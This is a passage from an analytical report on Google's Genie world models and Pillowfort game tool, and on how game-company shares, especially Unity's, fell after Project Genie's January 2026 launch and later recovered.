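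Yang also expected Genie 3 to have a real short-term effect on game engine companies, whereas Clarysse thought Unity would remain one of the main engines. So far Clarysse looks closer to the truth. In October, Google opened Playground, a site where people make and publish games with AI, and Indie Tooling reports that Unity is building a tool called Unity Spark for it. Google describes Spark as bringing Unity's own software to Playground, so Google is using a conventional engine for games even though it has Genie.

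### Have studios used Genie 4?

According to *谷歌Genie 4来了* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, Google said some game developers had turned rough ideas into worlds they could explore, using written instructions to try out visual styles, materials and ways of interacting before writing any engine code. Clarysse and De Ville had predicted this use in February.

However, Google didn't name any studios or say how many had tried this or whether any prototype led to a game. No studio appears to have published an account of using Genie 4 in production. Subscribers and developers have had access to the model only since mid-November, so a finished game would be surprising, but a studio could easily have described a prototype by now.

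The same report quotes Zhang Junbo, chief executive of Unity China, who doubts that anyone will generate a real game from one sentence. Zhang expects AI to transform production lines that once relied on dozens of kinds of specialist, and expects the engine to become the place where developers bring together AI models, art, code and publishing. Zhang sells an engine and so has an interest in this prediction, but the reasoning is sound, because a game also needs rules and balanced numbers, and someone has to keep it running for years.

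Google's November update didn't resolve Liao's objection. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists new features, including world chaining and an assistant that helps users create worlds through conversation, but doesn't mention a way to export a world as code.

A developer can now avoid the problem by leaving the world on Google's servers. gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026) suggests that developers could build Genie 4 into their games. An adult horror game might use it for a one-minute nightmare where the corridors are supposed to change. It wouldn't suit the rest of the game, because the picture responds too slowly and the sessions are too short.

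Google's clearest response to the complaints about usefulness was a separate product, Pillowfort, which it opened on 3 December 2026. *Try Pillowfort, an experimental game creation tool built with game creators* (Breece, 2026) presents it as a canvas for building, changing and exporting playable games. Pillowfort uses Google's Gemini 4 models to write code and make art, and users can download the whole project as a ZIP file. They can also pause the game, circle what they want to change and describe the change.

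According to Indie Tooling, Elliott Breece, a product manager at Google Labs, said developers had complained about AI tools that break working parts of a game when asked for a small tweak. Luton said something very similar in February. Google responded by having an AI write an ordinary program, in which a number can again define a jump.

Pillowfort also has a studio willing to be named, which Genie 4 lacks. Ustwo, which made *Monument Valley*, built two of the five launch games. Neither Google nor the trade site Game Developer published any comment from ustwo about how it used the tool. Nobody outside the test group has shown that Pillowfort can handle a messy prototype after 40 rounds of changes. If it can, game workers will have more reason to worry about Pillowfort than about Genie, because Pillowfort produces the code and art that studios now pay people to make.

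## What did the fall in game-company shares show?

Shares in several game companies fell sharply on Friday 30 January 2026, the day after Google released Project Genie, and Unity lost about a quarter of its value. The fall is good evidence that the launch frightened investors, but much weaker evidence of what the tool could do.

### How far did the shares fall?

Many of the published figures come from the middle of the trading day. Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported afternoon falls of 10% for Take-Two, over 12% for Roblox and 21% for Unity. Insider Gaming's *Gaming Stocks Fall Drastically After Google Project Genie Announcement* reported slightly larger falls, and one of 8.91% for the Polish studio CD Projekt.

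Stock Alarm's *Unity Software Inc* lists Unity's closing price as $38.40 on Thursday and $29.10 on Friday, a fall of 24.2%. Its lowest price on Friday was $27.54, 28.3% below Thursday's close. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* put the fall at 35%, but the prices it gives, $38.40 and $27.80, amount to a fall of about 28%.

Van Dreunen writes in *Engine failure* that shares fell 24% at Unity, 14% at Roblox and 8% at Take-Two. The Unity figure matches the closing price, so the other two are probably closing figures as well.

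| Company | Main exchange | Fall during trading, 30 January | Fall at the close, 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | New York Stock Exchange | 21% to 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Roblox | New York Stock Exchange | 12% to 13% | about 14% |
| Take-Two | Nasdaq | 10% to 11% | about 8% |
| CD Projekt | Warsaw | 8.91% | possibly 8% |
| Nintendo | Tokyo | about 8.7% in early reports | unconfirmed |

Quinn reports the 8% fall for CD Projekt in *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder* but doesn't specify whether it was at the close. Nintendo's figure is the least certain. Tokyo finishes trading before New York opens, so any fall during Friday's American session must have been in the US-traded certificates for Nintendo shares.

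### Did Google's launch cause the fall?

Shares can fall the day after a launch for reasons unrelated to it. To check whether the launch was the cause, an analyst subtracts the movement of the whole market, looks for other news about the company, and sees whether the price recovered. Unity is a good test case because its shares fell furthest.

The market calculation uses a number called beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Google Finance's *Unity Software Inc* listed Unity's beta as 2.11 in October 2026. The part of Friday's fall that the market doesn't explain is then

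−24.2% − (2.11 × the market's return that day).

A 1% drop in the market would account for about 2 percentage points of Unity's fall, leaving 22 unexplained. The market would have had to drop 11.5% to explain the whole fall. That would have been one of the worst days in its history, and nothing like it happened. Unity's beta may have been different in January, but not by nearly enough to explain the fall.

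The fall was also far larger than Unity's usual daily price moves. From 2 to 29 January, its closing price moved by an average of 2.7% a day, up or down, and never by more than 8%. Traders exchanged 87 million Unity shares on 30 January, almost ten times as many as the day before.

Unity had no results due until 11 February, so earnings don't explain the fall either. martinsvanda's *Gaming Stocks Under Fire* points out that software shares in general were weak. Unity had already lost 11% between Monday's close and Thursday's. Investors were probably nervous before they heard of Project Genie, but the launch is still the most likely trigger for Friday's fall.

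Almost all of Unity's fall came after trading began on Friday, though, which is odd because Google had announced the tool on Thursday and Peters had already published his review. The shares opened at $37.90, only 1.3% below Thursday's close. Some investors may have been slow to notice the news, and others may have sold because the price was dropping. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report argued that shareholders don't need to know anything about a technology, as long as they can guess how other shareholders will react to it.

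Later falls are harder to link to Genie. Unity's shares had fallen to $23.21 by 5 February, and Stoculator (2026) lists them at $17.13 on 26 March, 55% below their price before the launch. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) reports that by then new AI products were setting off losses in one industry after another, including trucking and financial data.

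Nintendo's shares fell 11% in Tokyo on 4 February, mainly for reasons specific to the company. It had kept its profit forecast at 350 billion yen when analysts expected 406 billion, according to Nussey (2026) in *Nintendo shares slide 11% as Switch 2 momentum fears grow*. Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026) also mentions the soaring price of memory chips, which spending on AI hardware had pushed up. AI therefore hurt Nintendo that week by making its consoles more expensive to build.

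Unity's shares recovered, closing at $40.81 on 6 August, up 15% in a day after good results, according to Google Finance, and at $45.44 on 7 October, 18% above their price before the launch. This suggests that investors overreacted in January, but it doesn't show that game engines are safe from world models. Moadel (2026) reports in *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* that Unity's advertising revenue grew by 35% in the second quarter, while revenue from the part of the business that includes the engine grew by only 2%.

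Roblox's shares have not recovered. They closed at $44.12 on 2 October, according to Equibles' *Roblox Corp*, about half the $87.28 that Stock Alarm's *Roblox Corporation* gives for 16 January. Many other things could have affected the company in eight months, so Genie can't explain the whole fall.

### What were investors afraid of?

If anyone could make a game in a minute, players might buy fewer games from Take-Two or spend less time on Roblox. Kachwala (2026) said in *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, a longer version of the Reuters story, that the tool could disrupt how games are made and force developers to adapt. The danger to Unity was more direct, because a studio that could generate its worlds might stop paying for an engine. Unity's larger fall fits this explanation.

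Investors could also have worried about Unity without expecting Genie to replace it. According to martinsvanda, most of Unity's recent revenue growth came from price increases. A cheap alternative that was good enough for some customers could make further increases harder.

AppLovin, which helps app makers find users through advertising, saw its shares fall 17%, more than Take-Two's, and neither fear explains the drop. Van Dreunen points out that AppLovin should be an obvious remedy for a glut of games, since their makers would need help getting noticed. Unless AppLovin had bad news of its own, some investors were apparently selling anything connected with games.

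### Did investors misunderstand how games are made?

Jason Schreier, who covers games for Bloomberg, said that the market misunderstands how games are made. Andrew Green, chief executive of Storygrounds, said in PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* that the market's reaction "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games".

The games consultancy Naavik said the mistake came from confusing world models with game engines. Some news coverage made the two easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware first described a tool that could "apparently create entire games", and only then explained that it made 60-second worlds.

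Several financial analysts also thought that investors had gone too far:

- Dylan Becker of William Blair told Bloomberg that worries about AI reducing the need for game developers were "overblown".
- Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI thought that investors were ignoring creativity and network effects, meaning that an online game is worth more to each player when their friends play it too.
- Andrew Marok of Raymond James raised his rating of Take-Two. He accepted that world models can generate environments but not that this makes engines obsolete, since a big publisher also has to deliver a reliable multiplayer game to a huge audience.
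- Piotr Poniatowski of mBank called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator", because users couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot.

Poniatowski is right about the January tool, but Google could fix problems like the missing crouch button. Coolbrith's argument would still hold if the model were much better, because people play Roblox partly to be with their friends, and more realistic graphics wouldn't give them that.

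Van Dreunen also doubts that players would want to make their own worlds even if the tool's quality and price improved, as many people say they will. He argues that people like having control "but only for the fun parts". They get tired of choosing what to watch on streaming services, and few took up the chance to design their own shoes online. Game stores are also already full, and players of the life simulation *inZOI* soon objected to its AI-generated items.

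This is a good reason to doubt that Genie would take many customers from *Grand Theft Auto*. It is less convincing for Roblox, where millions of people play in worlds made by other users. Van Dreunen also expects companies that rely mainly on technical skill to struggle as AI tools improve. If so, investors were right to mark down some game companies, even if they picked the wrong ones or did it too soon.

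Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, said he was surprised by the reaction. In The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*, he called Google's release "a great sign of things to come" and said investors were wrong to think that new tools would become entertainment by themselves, because "tools are not entertainment experiences." That claim is too sweeping, since building things is much of the fun of *Minecraft*. But Take-Two could point to a strong quarter, with net bookings (roughly, the value of what it sold) of $1.76 billion, above its highest forecast of $1.6 billion.

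Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued in a longer reply on X that world models alone are unsuitable for games that have to behave the same way each time, because the models' output is "probabilistic". He said Unity could turn that output into a rough scene, and developers could add physics, rules and ways to make money. Unity's AI agents, he said, could already build scenes from ordinary video. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, the maker of Unreal Engine, similarly expected AI based on engines and AI based on world models to keep overtaking each other until they merge.

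Bromberg's description of Genie is accurate, although he had an interest in calming shareholders. His plan would also answer Liao's complaint that studios can't export a Genie world, if Unity can make it work. But on 11 February he told investors that a coming version of Unity's AI would let developers "prompt full casual games into existence". That is reassuring for Unity, but it makes the threat of cheap competition look more serious for companies that sell casual games.

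### Did later releases move the same shares?

When Google began the worldwide rollout of Project Genie on 19 May, Unity's shares fell 2.2%, from $26.80 to $26.20, and they hardly changed the next day. A daily move of that size is ordinary for Unity. Investors may have lost interest in the tool by then, or the price may already have reflected their fears.

The reaction to Google's partnership with Unity on 7 October is a better example of investors distinguishing between companies. That morning, Moadel reported that Unity was up 4%, Roblox down 4% and Take-Two down 0.3%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 0.4%. Relative to the market, Unity was up 4.4%, Roblox was down 3.6% and Take-Two was almost unchanged. These moves make sense because Unity would supply the engine for Google's new tool, and Roblox would have to compete with it.

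Even these figures should be treated with caution, because Moadel's article appeared at 9:11 a.m., before regular trading opened on the New York exchanges, and Unity finished the day up only 1.1%.

Nobody appears to have reported a similar fall after Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October or released it to subscribers on 18 November. 第一财经 quoted an internet user's joke that game studios were holding a long meeting that day, but did not report a fall in shares.

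Other events would make a small effect difficult to detect. Roblox's shares fell in after-hours trading on 29 October, after it published its results (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*). Take-Two released *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November, the day after subscribers got Genie 4. The game took 31.4% of all measured gaming attention in its launch week, and attention to live-service games, which studios keep updating for years, fell by 26% (Smith, 2026, *GTA VI’s launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention*). Changes in Take-Two's and Roblox's share prices that week would therefore mostly reflect the game's release rather than Genie.

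### What can a share price show?

A share price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years, so they can sell because of a tool that barely works yet. Suppose that on Thursday investors saw no threat to Unity, and that on Friday they thought there was a probability *p* that world models would eventually make its shares worthless. The new price would be

$38.40 × (1 − *p*) = $29.10, so *p* ≈ 0.24.

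The whole fall to $29.10 could therefore mean that investors saw a 24% chance of ruin, or that they were sure Unity would survive but earn 24% less. The price doesn't show which belief investors held, or how many people sold only because they expected others to.

Project Genie's faults don't prove that investors were foolish. An investor could have known that its tracks turned into grass and still thought a later model had a one-in-four chance of destroying Unity's business. That estimate looks too high now, but Unity's recovery doesn't prove it was unreasonable in January.

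The fall is even weaker evidence about the tool itself. DeepMind had shown Genie 3 almost six months earlier, so the main news in January was that Google was letting subscribers use it. Citing the fall as proof that Genie threatens game makers would also be circular, since the shares fell partly because investors already believed it might.
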